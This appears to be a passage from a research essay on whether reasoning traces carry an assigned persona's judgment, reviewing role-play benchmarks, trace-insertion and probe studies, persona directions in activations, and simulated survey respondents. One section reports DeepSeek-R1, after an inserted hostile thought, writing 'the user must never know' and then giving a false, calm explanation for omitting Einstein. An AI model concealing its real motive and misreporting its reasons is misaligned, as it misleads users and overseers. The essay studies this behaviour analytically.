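$$S = 5 - 0.5\,D - 0.1\,D_m + 0.15\,T$$

where D is the sum of the ratings, D_m is the worst single rating and T is the number of turns the character speaks. A character with four turns and one lapse of severity 4 would score 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 3.2.

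The average score across all models fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14, then 2.71, then 2.62 for villains. Seven of the models could run with or without reasoning. The last row below leaves out Qwen3-Max, whose scores fell sharply at three of the four levels when it reasoned.

| | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 3.23 | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.59 |
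| With reasoning | 3.23 | 3.09 | 2.69 | 2.57 |
| Change, all seven models | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Change, without Qwen3-Max | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Yi and colleagues suggest that reasoning may slightly interfere with playing less virtuous characters, perhaps by making the model overcautious, but their detailed scores give little support for this. Excluding Qwen3-Max, reasoning made no difference to villain scores on average, and Grok 4 Fast improved at every moral level. The score gap between paragons and villains was 0.64 without reasoning and 0.65 with it.

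The gap also appears with reasoning switched off, so reasoning can't be its main cause. Yi and colleagues attribute it to safety training, which teaches models to be honest and kind. In support of this, the negative traits that lowered villains' scores the most were hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. Models also tended to replace scheming with open aggression. In one scene between two manipulative rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and physical threats.

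The case for blaming safety training is incomplete, though. Villains lost even more points on loyalty than on hypocrisy, 3.74 against 3.55, and no safety training discourages loyalty. Yi and colleagues say the drop is disproportionately large for strongly safety-trained models such as Claude, but without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell 0.64 points between paragons and villains, exactly the average for the seven models. They did not test any model before its safety training. A manipulative character may simply be harder to write, because the writer has to keep track of what the character wants, what they pretend to want and what everyone else believes.

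Safety training is still a better explanation than reasoning for why models play villains too nicely. It would affect an answer whether or not the model wrote a trace first, so a reply that is too nice for its character is weak evidence that the model reasoned as the assistant rather than as the character.

### Does the 2025 result still hold?

In *FURINA* (October 2025), Wu, Jiang and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of role-play with thinking on and off. They placed 20 characters, half established and half newly invented, in group conversations and had GPT-4.1 compare each model's reply with one GPT-4.1 had written. A model whose replies were all judged equal to GPT-4.1's would score 16.7 out of 100, and it would need better replies to score higher. Each cell shows the English score without thinking, then with it.

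| Model | All characters | Established | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13.4 → 14.0 | 13.5 → 17.0 | 13.4 → 10.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 14.8 → 27.3 | 16.8 → 32.8 | 12.4 → 21.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 22.8 → 31.7 | 24.4 → 37.6 | 20.9 → 25.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 36.2 → 36.5 | 40.8 → 42.0 | 31.2 → 30.5 |

Thinking helped the two larger Qwen3 models a lot and made almost no difference to Claude. In Chinese, all four models improved. Reasoning therefore does not harm role-play as a general rule, contrary to a claim made earlier the same year.

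The gains were mostly for established characters. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws more on what a model already knows about a character than on details in the prompt. This fits the loss of attention to instructions that Li and colleagues measured. It is a problem for newly written profiles like Varga's, because the model knows nothing else about her.

Thinking also increased what Wu and colleagues call role-playing hallucinations in all three Qwen3 models on the Chinese part of the test. These are false statements about an established character's world or, for invented characters, contradictions of the prompt. The measure is indirect, because a language model looked for signs of these errors in GPT-4.1's written comments on the replies. Still, a judge can evidently rate a reply as livelier and better overall even when it departs further from the profile.

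No study from 2026 appears to have switched thinking on and off in a current model and scored how faithfully it played a character. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of conversation. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied emotional support. They first compared different models and concluded that reasoning hurts, but withdrew that conclusion after switching thinking on and off within 11 models and finding that none got significantly worse with it on. Feng and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, so their result has the same weakness as that first comparison.

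With thinking on, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B scored higher on most of the dialogue benchmarks in *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) and wrote about four to five times as much text. *PerSo* (2026) had Qwen3.5 models infer what people in persuasive conversations believe and intend, a skill also needed to plan a character's reply. Thinking helped when the text left a lot to work out. It slightly lowered accuracy at all three model sizes when people had made their beliefs fairly plain, and the middle-sized model's accuracy on intentions fell from 73.8% to 66.5%.

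Averages may also hide much of what thinking does. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested five Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered the share of prompts they got fully right by at most 3.5 points, but between 10 and 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. Thinking helped with instructions that require planning across the whole answer and hurt with those that depend on exact wording, partly because it made some answers longer. If role-play works similarly, thinking could help a model build Varga's whole argument about the three studies but still let it add a comforting last line she would never have written.

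## Does the reasoning trace decide the answer?

Suppose a model playing Varga writes a trace in which she notices that the student's effect halves whenever the sample quadruples, and then, in its reply, tells the student to stop. If the model would have given the same answer after any other trace, her reasoning is just more role-play and makes no difference to the student. If the answer does depend on the trace, her suspicion can change the advice, and so can any mistake or prejudice the model writes in her name.

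Reading a response can't settle this, but with open models, researchers can write part of the trace themselves and see whether the answer changes.

### Putting a thought into the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted thoughts into the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models. They chose 50 requests for lists of five in which one item almost always came up, such as Albert Einstein among the greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then added a first-person thought to the trace saying to leave that item out, and let the model continue as if the words were its own.

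One version of the thought gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. The other gave a hostile reason, that Einstein was human and "I hate human". Each model answered each request 100 times per condition. Hao and colleagues then asked why the item was missing, and a language model judged whether the answering model admitted the inserted reason.

| Model | Item listed, nothing inserted | Item listed, plausible reason | Item listed, hostile reason | Plausible reason admitted | Hostile reason admitted |
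|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

So the text of a trace can change an answer a lot. The prompt was the same in every condition, yet an item that had been almost certain to appear was usually missing.

But the inserted thought contained a decision as well as a reason, and the decision probably accounted for most of the effect on the answer. For Qwen3-235B, it hardly mattered whether the reason was plausible or hateful. In one of R1's responses, the hostile thought rules out Einstein for being human, but the model then lists Marie Curie, Niels Bohr, Enrico Fermi, Richard Feynman and Alan Turing, with Einstein among the honourable mentions. R1 kept Einstein off the main list, as the thought had decided, but ignored the reason, which would have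 ruled out the other five as well.

This matters for personas because they are supposed to supply the reasons. Inserting "I'd tell them to stop" into Varga's trace would very likely affect the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether inserting only her suspicion, without a verdict, would also affect it.

### Two voices in one response

The models rarely admitted the hostile reason. Some of the other admission rates may be artificially low, because the paper is inconsistent about which responses got the follow-up question. It describes asking only when the item was missing, but also reports a follow-up for all 30,000 responses with an inserted thought. If the second account is right, R1 was often asked about an omission it hadn't made. Counting only the answers that dropped the item would then raise its admission rate from 35.3% to about 63% for plausible reasons, but only from 5.1% to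 about 7% for hostile ones.

In the Einstein example, R1's trace for the follow-up question gives "personal resentment toward humanity" as the reason for excluding him. It also contains a plan to explain the exclusion by the dates of his work, and the words "the user must never know". The answer gives a calm explanation that the list favours scientists whose defining achievements came later in the century. Both texts are in the first person, but the answer never mentions the resentment.

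R1's instructions said that its thinking section was private and hidden from the user, and the inserted thought described the exclusion as "my own decision". The researchers had more or less given R1 a character with a secret, and it played that character well. The example is therefore weak evidence that R1 conceals motives of its own, but it is good evidence that one response can contain two first-person speakers who disagree, and that the polite one can take over completely when the answer begins.

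A trace in Varga's voice therefore doesn't guarantee that the answer expresses her view. Asking her afterwards wouldn't show whether it does, because the model could produce an explanation that suits Varga as easily as it produced one that suits a historian of science.

Hao and colleagues also put the hostile thought in different places when they asked R1 for the five most important American presidents. When the thought was in the user's message, the model treated it in the trace as the user's wish to exclude Abraham Lincoln, and later said so. When it was in the system prompt, the model referred in the trace to something in "the assistant's think section", as a narrator might. The model continued the thought as "I" only when it was in the trace itself.

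This is one request to one model, but it suggests why a persona prompt might produce narrator reasoning. A profile in the prompt is text about somebody, which a model can discuss from the outside, whereas words already in the trace look like the model's own thinking. This may be why Deli Chen's trick of dictating the opening of a DeepSeek trace sometimes works.

### Was the answer already settled?

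Inserting a thought into a model's reasoning trace can change its answer. The traces models write themselves may not usually have this effect, because a model might settle on an answer first and then write a trace to match.

Researchers test whether a model decides before it reasons by using probes, small classifiers trained to make predictions from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally at each token). In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool. In some cases, the probe could predict this before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, the model's behaviour flipped in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model often rationalised the new decision in its trace.

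How early an answer becomes readable seems to depend on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and the larger GPT-OSS model. On easy questions that mostly required recall, a probe could identify the final answer long before a monitor could from the text. On hard science questions, the traces looked more like genuine reasoning. Stopping the trace when the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easy questions and up to 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

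However, if a probe can read an answer from a model's internal state, the model hasn't necessarily settled on that answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a model about to write the name of an option must represent that name, whether or not it will choose that option. They trained one probe to predict the final answer and another to predict the option that the text was about to mention, and tested both just before a wrong option appeared. In Qwen3.5-4B, working on an artificial puzzle, the probe for the next option mentioned was right 97% of the time. The probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, against 19% by chance.

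The order reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned about general knowledge questions: probes could read the final answer more easily than the next mention. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the kind of probe between these tests, so we can't tell which change caused the reversal. The early-decision results remain plausible, but the probes may partly detect words that are about to appear.

Varga's trace is least likely to affect the answer when the advice is obvious. If a model can tell from the prompt that the student should stop, her trace may only justify a conclusion the model would have reached anyway. Her thinking could matter more in a difficult case, although Kwon and colleagues found signs that instructions about the trace work worst on difficult problems.

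### Right answers after invalid working

Even a trace that helps to produce an answer may not be a sound argument for it. Soundness is hard to check in ordinary prose, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial arithmetic problems for which software has an exact record of how each quantity depends on the others. In one problem, the task is to find how many organs a salt marsh has, given the number of ilea (part of the gut) and salivary glands in each manatee and the number of manatees in each salt marsh. The arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 21 + 18 makes 16.

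A trace was valid if it passed four checks:

- it defined every quantity before using it
- each step used exactly the quantities that the problem called for
- the arithmetic was right
- it ended with the quantity in the question

The researchers trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested the models on longer problems.

| Operations in the problem | Right answers | Right answers that followed an invalid trace |
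|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On problems with 23 operations, about half of the invalid traces with right answers were well formed and had correct arithmetic. They failed because a step used the wrong quantity or named one that wasn't in the problem, which a reader would notice only by comparing the trace with the problem. Some of these errors may be harmless. In the manatee example, the number of salivary glands happens to equal the number of manatees, so a trace that used one for the other would fail the check but still get the right total.

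The researchers also trained models on damaged traces. One model, trained on traces from different problems, never wrote a valid trace but correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range. A model trained to answer without a trace got 88% right, so the mismatched traces lowered accuracy.

When the words in roughly the first 30% of each trace's sentences were scrambled, none of the traces passed the checks, but on problems with 15 operations the model scored 75%, compared with 25% for the model without a trace. The rest of each trace was still in order and probably accounted for much of the gain, but a trace can be useful without being a valid derivation.

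Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that each new token draws on what the model computed at every earlier position, as well as the words there. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token has 64,000 such links to earlier positions. A reasoning trace can therefore pass on information that its wording doesn't express. *State over Tokens* (2025) accordingly treats reasoning tokens as an important part of the process that leads to an answer, but not as a faithful explanation of it.

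Puduppully and colleagues note that their models are small and that they didn't measure whether traces record the computation behind an answer. Their clearest lesson for role-play may come from a side experiment. On these problems, models trained on traces with no unnecessary steps compute only what the question needs, which earlier researchers took as a sign of planning. Models trained on traces that computed everything wrote such economical traces only 40% of the time at 15 operations, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

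Varga's suspicion of small samples could be a habit of this kind. If sceptical scientists in the training examples usually complain about sample size, a model may learn to do the same when it plays one. One way to test this would be to ask her about something unrelated to sample size, such as whether the student should change supervisors, and see whether she still brings it up.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) studies image generators, so it does not settle this question, despite its title. These systems write a short passage before they draw, and the researchers replaced that passage with other text. One generator's own passage, of about 130 words, improved its pictures by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 2. Filler of similar length made them very slightly worse, and one sentence from an unrelated language model did about as well as the generator's own passage.

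In an image generator, the passage has to reach a renderer that learned from captions, whereas a language model continues its own text. Xu, Zeng and Zhao say that conclusions about language models don't transfer to image generators, and the same difference makes it hard to apply findings about image generators to language models. But a researcher could use the same method on a language model, replacing Varga's trace with filler, a narrator's notes on her, or another psychologist's thoughts, and comparing the advice that follows.

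### Finding the default assistant in a model's activations

All of this concerns the words of a trace. Researchers can also study which character a model represents internally while it writes. *The Assistant Axis* provides one tool for this, a direction in a model's activations that was found by comparing personas and has the default assistant near one end.

The researchers wrote five persona prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and combined them with 240 questions. A language model judged whether each response was in character. For the responses that passed, the researchers averaged the activations over all the response tokens, which gave one vector for each role. They did the same for the default assistant on the same questions. With N roles, the axis v is the difference between the assistant's vector and the average role's:

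$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\bar{h}_{r}$$

The position of any new activation h along the axis is its projection, ⟨h, v⟩ / ‖v‖. A high value means the model's state resembles its state when it acts as the default assistant.

The researchers found that the direction along which the roles differed most from one another was nearly the same as the axis in all three models they tested, so the axis wasn't simply a product of this subtraction. When told to be an economist, Qwen 3 32B said that Alibaba had developed it, but after the researchers pushed it away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

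The researchers then followed conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing help, and moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. But the researchers averaged these measurements over the tokens of each response, which had no reasoning trace. Only Qwen had reasoning training, and they had switched off its thinking mode.

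Other work suggests that the default assistant doesn't disappear when a model takes on a role. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, into thousands of narrower features. They compared the default assistant with four assigned personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy) and with characters in stories the model wrote. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and all four personas, including the dog. Most of the assistant's features were almost absent when the model wrote a story.

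Marks and colleagues left open whether a model told to be Ethan Thompson writes him directly or writes the Assistant playing him. In Gemma, an assigned persona looks more like the Assistant in a role, while a story character looks more like one the model writes directly. "You are Ilona Varga" and "write a story about Ilona Varga" might therefore produce different thinking, though the Gemma study covers only one-line personas and very short responses.

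G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, found another sign of the Assistant in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. When the model played a pirate or a dragon and had to judge whether it had written a text, the best predictor of its judgments was how surprising the text was to that character compared with how surprising it was to the Assistant. Few other characters predicted the judgments as well when they replaced the Assistant in this comparison. The result is a correlation, and the study again included no reasoning traces.

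### Measuring the persona on trace tokens

Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) came closest to a measurement on the trace itself. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, they projected activations onto "persona" directions at every step of a model's reasoning. However, their eight personas are stages of problem-solving, such as planner, explorer and verifier, and nobody had told the models to play a character.

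The results give reason for caution about the method. In two of the four models, the most active direction matched the kind of reasoning in the text no better than a guess from overall frequencies. The directions could help predict whether an answer would be correct, but random directions did about as well. Pushing the models along the chosen directions at chosen moments improved accuracy in three of them but cut it from 53.0% to 38.5% in the fourth.

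No published study appears to have measured whether an assigned character shows up in a model's activations during the reasoning trace. Someone could test this by giving a reasoning model Varga's profile and using the method behind the Assistant Axis to compare its activations during the trace with those during the answer. If the activations looked like the default assistant's throughout the trace and changed when the answer began, that would be good evidence that the persona reaches only the answer.

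The axis would be poor at detecting Varga, though it would pick up a pirate more easily. Researchers, analysts and consultants are already near its assistant end, so she might barely shift the model's position on it even if the model were thinking as her. The researcher would instead need a direction specific to Varga, found by comparing responses with and without her profile.

A narrator's trace is full of thoughts about Varga, so it might also activate that direction, as a trace written by her would. An impatient "Oh" might activate it too, since a direction learned from whole responses includes their style. Han and colleagues also showed that a probe can easily pick up the next few words. The researcher would have to compare in-character traces with narrator traces about the same person, and with traces that copy her manner but use the assistant's argument.

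A direction learned from answers may also mean something different in a trace, so it would be safer to calibrate it on traces whose speaker is already clear. RAPO's per-token comparison, with and without the profile, could help find where the profile affects the text.

Even a clean result would show only that the model represents Varga while it reasons. To test whether this affects its advice, the researcher would have to suppress her direction during the trace but not the answer, and see whether the advice changes.

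### What an in-character trace is evidence of

An in-character trace is strong evidence that the persona has reached the model's working text, which refutes the strictest version of the view that it reaches only the answer. Judging by the inserted thoughts, a verdict in the trace will probably carry over into the answer. The trace is much weaker evidence that the persona's reasons produced the verdict, since R1 could drop Einstein from its list for being human and still include five other humans.

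A fairer test of Varga's reasons would use traces that leave out the verdict. In one trace, she could suspect that the student had reported only the analyses that worked. In another, she could suspect that the larger studies had used a worse measure of the effect. Both suspicions fit her profile, but the first should lead her to ask for every analysis and the second to ask about the measure. The test would also hide the profile while the model writes the answer, so that the profile couldn't shape the advice directly. If the advice matched the suspicion in each trace, her reasoning would be helping to determine it. If the student got the same advice both times, the trace would show how the model writes Varga, but not how it decided what to tell the student.

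## Whose judgment does an emulated person's answer express?

People who ask a model to speak as a particular person sometimes want that person's opinion, and it is worth most where it differs from what the model would have told them anyway. Suppose another student asks Varga whether to build a thesis on an elegant new theory whose only support is one study of 50 people. The default assistant would tell the student to go ahead and replicate the study first. Varga, who trusts large samples over clever theories, would say no. A model with her profile might still reply:

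> Go ahead, but replicate that study in your first chapter. And don't fall in love with the theory.

This is blunt, and the warning about theories sounds like her. But the decision is the default assistant's.

Let x be the problem, P the profile, d the process by which the model reaches a decision, and "render" the step that puts the decision into words. If the model decides without using the profile, then

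$$\text{answer} = \text{render}(d(x),\, P)$$

Here the answer expresses the default assistant's judgment in the person's prose, because the decision depends only on x and rendering changes only the wording. The model would therefore reach the same decision on the same problem whichever of two people with opposite opinions it emulated. If one of them would really have decided that way, the match is a coincidence.

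If the profile enters the decision, then

$$\text{answer} = \text{render}(d(x, P),\, P)$$

and replacing Varga with an enthusiastic theorist can change the advice. This is what in-character reasoning is supposed to achieve.

A narrator does something in between. It replaces the student's problem with a question about a person, q_P(x), meaning "what would Varga decide about x?", and answers that:

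$$\text{answer} = \text{render}(d(q_P(x)),\, P)$$

The default assistant still uses its own judgment here, but it is judging what Varga would decide, and the thesis matters only insofar as it would affect her decision. If the prediction is good, the student gets Varga's decision even though the model never thought as her. Swapping profiles can expose a model that ignores them, but it can't distinguish a narrator from a model that thinks in character, because both use the problem and the profile.

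The argument is sound only where the model settles the matter without the profile and then keeps to its decision when rendering the answer. The model may draw on the profile in the prompt even if its trace never mentions Varga. Rendering may also change the decision, since a blunt voice can easily turn "probably not, unless you can find 1,000 participants" into "no".

### Two emulators with the same score

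In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no questions, a person agrees with the default model on 70. Emulator A always gives the default model's answer. Emulator B tries to use the person's profile but makes many mistakes. The table shows how often each emulator and a coin flip match the person.

| | Person agrees with default (70 questions) | Person disagrees with default (30 questions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
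| Emulator A | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Emulator B | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Coin toss | 35 | 15 | 50 |

A and B have the same total, but A never reproduces any of the person's distinctive opinions, so a user who already has the default model learns nothing from A.

B departs from the default model on 16 of the 30 questions where the person does (53%), about the same as the 15 expected from a coin. B still does better than a coin overall because it departs on only 16 of the 70 questions where the person doesn't (23%), while a coin would depart on about half of them. A never departs. So a tester should look first at the questions where the person disagrees with the default model, and then check that the emulator doesn't depart just as often on the rest.

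Unlike A, B also helps the user predict whether the person departs from the default model. Before consulting B, the user knows only that the person does so 30% of the time. That chance rises to 50% when B departs from the default and falls to 21% when B agrees with it.

Totals hide individual errors in practice too. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes an attempt to simulate real survey participants' answers. The simulated approval rating for President Trump was about four points off, but the model gave the opposite answer for about 20% of the people who disapproved. Errors in the other direction presumably cancelled many of these. For small subgroups, the error reached 30 points. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but that doesn't affect how individual errors cancel in a total.

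### Consulting an emulated researcher

Some AI safety proposals rely on emulating human reasoning. In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture proposed building systems that reason in human-like ways, so that people could understand them and predict their limits. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues considered asking a predictive model for work that human AI safety researchers would produce. Both ideas depend on the output following how people actually think. An emulator like A would instead produce the default model's research and attribute it to a human.

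The most serious consequence is that emulated people may not provide independent second opinions. Suppose a user asks five emulated researchers a question and goes with the majority. If each were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about 0.9% of the time. If all five share the default model's judgment, they make the same errors, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time. The user would also see five people with different backgrounds and temperaments agree, which looks like strong confirmation.

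Imitating a person's style makes the problem worse. A colleague who recognises Varga's prose has good reason to expect her scepticism behind it, because in a real person the two come together. An emulator can copy the prose without the scepticism, and the colleague may then check its argument less carefully than one from an anonymous chatbot.

The fault can also stay hidden for a long time. A well-known researcher's published opinions are in the profile, the training data or both, so an emulator can repeat them without being able to reason its way to them. It will do well on tests against the published record, and its errors will start to show on problems the person has never written about, which is when a user most needs the emulation. Morris, Leff and Enns's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, also from Verasight, compared simulated answers with real ones from a survey of 1,500 people. The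 simulated answers came close on the most common poll questions but failed on most novel ones. Switching to GPT-5 with chain-of-thought reasoning and adding more information about each participant did not reliably help.

### Surveys: a typical answer for the profile

On surveys of attitudes, simulated people's answers differ substantially, which would not happen if models ignored their profiles. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey. They used 500 people from each of 28 countries and compared answers to 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion.

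The profile explained 19% of the variation in the real people's answers. On the same scale, the variation it produced was 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. So the models' answers depend on the profile far more than the real people's answers seem to.

The simulated answers correlated more strongly with what a typical person with the profile would say than the real people's own answers did. The correlation was 0.59 for Gemini, 0.55 for GPT-5-mini and 0.44 for the real people. The models' answers correlated less with those of the particular person behind each profile, at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

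Those last figures are not as bad as they look. Even a perfect estimate of the typical answer for a profile would correlate only about 0.44 with individuals' answers, because people with the same profile answer differently. If the profile were the only link between a simulated answer and the real person, the expected correlation for Gemini would be about 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26, which is close to what Suchecki and Florès found. The models appear to recover some of what the profile reveals and nothing else about the person.

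An emulated person's answer is closest to the narrator's case. The model seems to judge what someone of this type would say, relying on a few cues. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential attribute from the profile, the second most influential took its place in 13 of the 15 questions. Asking the same simulated person again didn't restore the missing individuality either, since the repeated answers varied only 12% as much as those of real people with the same profile.

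This suggests that an emulated researcher could fail differently from Emulator A. The answer may depend heavily on Varga's profile and still express the opinion of a generic sceptical psychologist rather than Varga's. The same reliance on cues could also make emulated colleagues more alike than the real ones. Across the 15 questions, the real answers varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, and the simulated answers varied along about five.

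### Does thinking first help?

*General Decision Models* (2026) tested how well Qwen3.5-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash could predict real people's survey answers from their demographic profiles, with thinking on and off. The test covered 277,500 respondent-question pairs. Thinking helped both models in all ten subject areas, by 2.5 to 3.2 points overall. Without thinking, DeepSeek was right 37.9% of the time. The gain from thinking counts against the idea that it pulls a model back to its own opinions.

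Predictions about groups show no such gain. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how a whole population's answers would be distributed across the options. A score of 0 means a model did no better than giving every option the same share, and 100 means a perfect match.

| Model | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.80 | 39.46 |
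| o4-mini | 27.77 | 28.99 |
| GPT-4.1, step-by-step prompt | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3, step-by-step prompt | 32.89 | 33.16 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the simulated people too rational, since many real answers come from quick rules of thumb.

When the prompt narrowed the population to one group, such as people of a certain age or religion, scores fell more for the models that reasoned. Claude's score fell by 3.1 points without reasoning and by 4.6 with it. DeepSeek-R1 lost 3.8 points, while DeepSeek-V3, its relative without reasoning training, lost 1.3. This is what one would expect if reasoning pushes a model toward a general answer rather than the group's own. However, there are only two such comparisons, and Hu and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which groups differ.

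Their comparison of 13 models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, resembles the 100-question example. Tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where most people agree but made them worse on the questions that divided people most. Tuned models would score well on a benchmark made up largely of easy questions with broad agreement, and the score would hide their weakness on divisive ones.

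Choices in experiments may differ from opinions in surveys. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and measured the probability models gave to each choice a participant made. Reasoning models fitted the choices slightly worse than the pre-trained models they came from, by 0.14 standard deviations. Models with ordinary instruction tuning were worse by 0.11, so most of the loss may not be due to reasoning.

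Binz and colleagues then gave models each participant's age, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results. This barely changed the predictions, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. The small effects could mean that a profile doesn't reach a model's decisions, or that these profiles added little useful information. The transcripts cover whole sessions, so a model predicting someone's fortieth choice probably had the first 39 as input, and those reveal more than an age does. Many of the tasks also have little to do with biography. In one, participants judged whether "bunkpunk" was an English word.

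Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, found that extended reasoning made models weigh evidence more like people do. In their game, one of four buttons turns red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players test buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then name the biased one. People succeeded in about 61% of games, and a perfect player would succeed in 67.8%. Even with extended reasoning, the models chose which buttons to test less well than people did.

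People play this game nearly optimally, so a model that gets better at it also behaves more like them. On a problem where people reliably go wrong, the same improvement would make the model less like them. The game also involved no personas, and becoming more like the average player makes a model more like Varga only where she is average.

### Negotiators and home batteries

Simulated negotiations can test whether different roles lead to different behaviour. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had models play five parties bargaining over a regulation, including a bank, a trade association and a public-interest group. Each party had its own goals and limits. They had 15 turns, after which an authority would settle any open issues.

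None of 135 negotiations ended in agreement with the developers' reasoning modes on, and one of 180 did with reasoning off. Agreement was possible, since agents that kept structured private notes on concessions and open issues reached it in 141 of 180 negotiations. Simple hand-written programs that conceded as time ran out reached it in 14 of 15.

GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counter-proposal on every turn of every negotiation, whichever party it was playing. The parties had conflicting goals but negotiated the same way, and it failed for all of them. DeepSeek V3.2's uniformity was harder to notice. In an electricity-rationing scenario, its agents softened their positions in 93% of runs and never followed the same path twice, yet all 15 ended without a deal. A reader of those transcripts would see lively, distinct characters. However, Andric had no human negotiators for comparison, and holding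 out may be fairly sensible when an authority will decide in the end.

In other settings, a model's role can greatly change its decisions. In Chen, Karaduman and Kuang's *Behavioral Generative Agents for Energy Operations* (2025), models managed a home battery for 20 days. Each day the price of electricity was $5 or $10 per unit, with equal probability, and the model could buy a unit, sell one or do nothing. Energy left over at the end was worth nothing. The personas were a logical doctoral student (the Thinker), an older woman with practical financial experience (the Realist) and an actor who prefers intuition to calculation (the Feeler).

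OpenAI's o1-preview separated the personas best. In a difficult price scenario, its Thinker stayed close to the mathematically optimal strategy. Its Feeler did about as well as a simple rule of buying low and selling high, and kept more energy in reserve. After a simulated blackout, the Feeler held back even more energy, often at a loss, while the Thinker hardly changed its strategy. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini also played a competent Thinker, but the explanations they wrote for the different personas overlapped much more than o1-preview's did.

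A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *O1-preview outperforms o1, o3, and deepseek in role-play heterogenous personas*, presents these experiments as its writer's own. It says that o1, o3 and DeepSeek are good at the calculations but fail to play people who may be bad at maths. This is what render(d(x), P) predicts: the model solves the problem, then states the solution in the persona's voice. But the paper has no results for the full o1 or o3, so the claim about those models rests on the post. o1-preview is also a reasoning model, so reasoning training doesn't make this failure inevitable.

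Chen and colleagues note that the Feeler's messages during the blackout contain no numbers. But those messages were visible output and o1-preview's trace was hidden, so the model may have done the sums and left them out. The Feeler's lower earnings are better evidence because they come from its decisions. They still don't show that the model decided as an intuitive person would, since the study has no human data and a prompt describing someone who avoids calculation is close to an instruction to choose a simpler strategy.

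### What would the character do?

In *Character is Destiny*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 1,462 decisions that authors had already made in 388 novels and turned each into a question with four options. The wrong options had to be plausible for an arbitrary person. This is a good way to find disagreements, because a model that picks what most people would do should often be wrong.

One example is Michael Corleone from *The Godfather*, who could ask the government for help against his family's enemies. He chooses murder instead, partly because he has seen the police working with those enemies. A default assistant would surely recommend going to the authorities. The question about Jean Valjean, who reveals his identity to save an innocent man from the gallows, is less useful because a model with no information about him would give the same answer if it picked the most ethical option.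 Xu and colleagues didn't report what the models would choose without a character, so nobody can separate the two kinds of question in their scores.

GPT-4 did best, at 68.0%, using a method that first finds the parts of the character's description that bear on the choice and then retrieves related passages. Three students also took part of the test, on novels they did not know:

| Material | GPT-4 | Students |
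|---|---|---|
| Description and retrieved passages | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| Description and passages chosen for the decision | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Everything before the decision | – | 92.0% |

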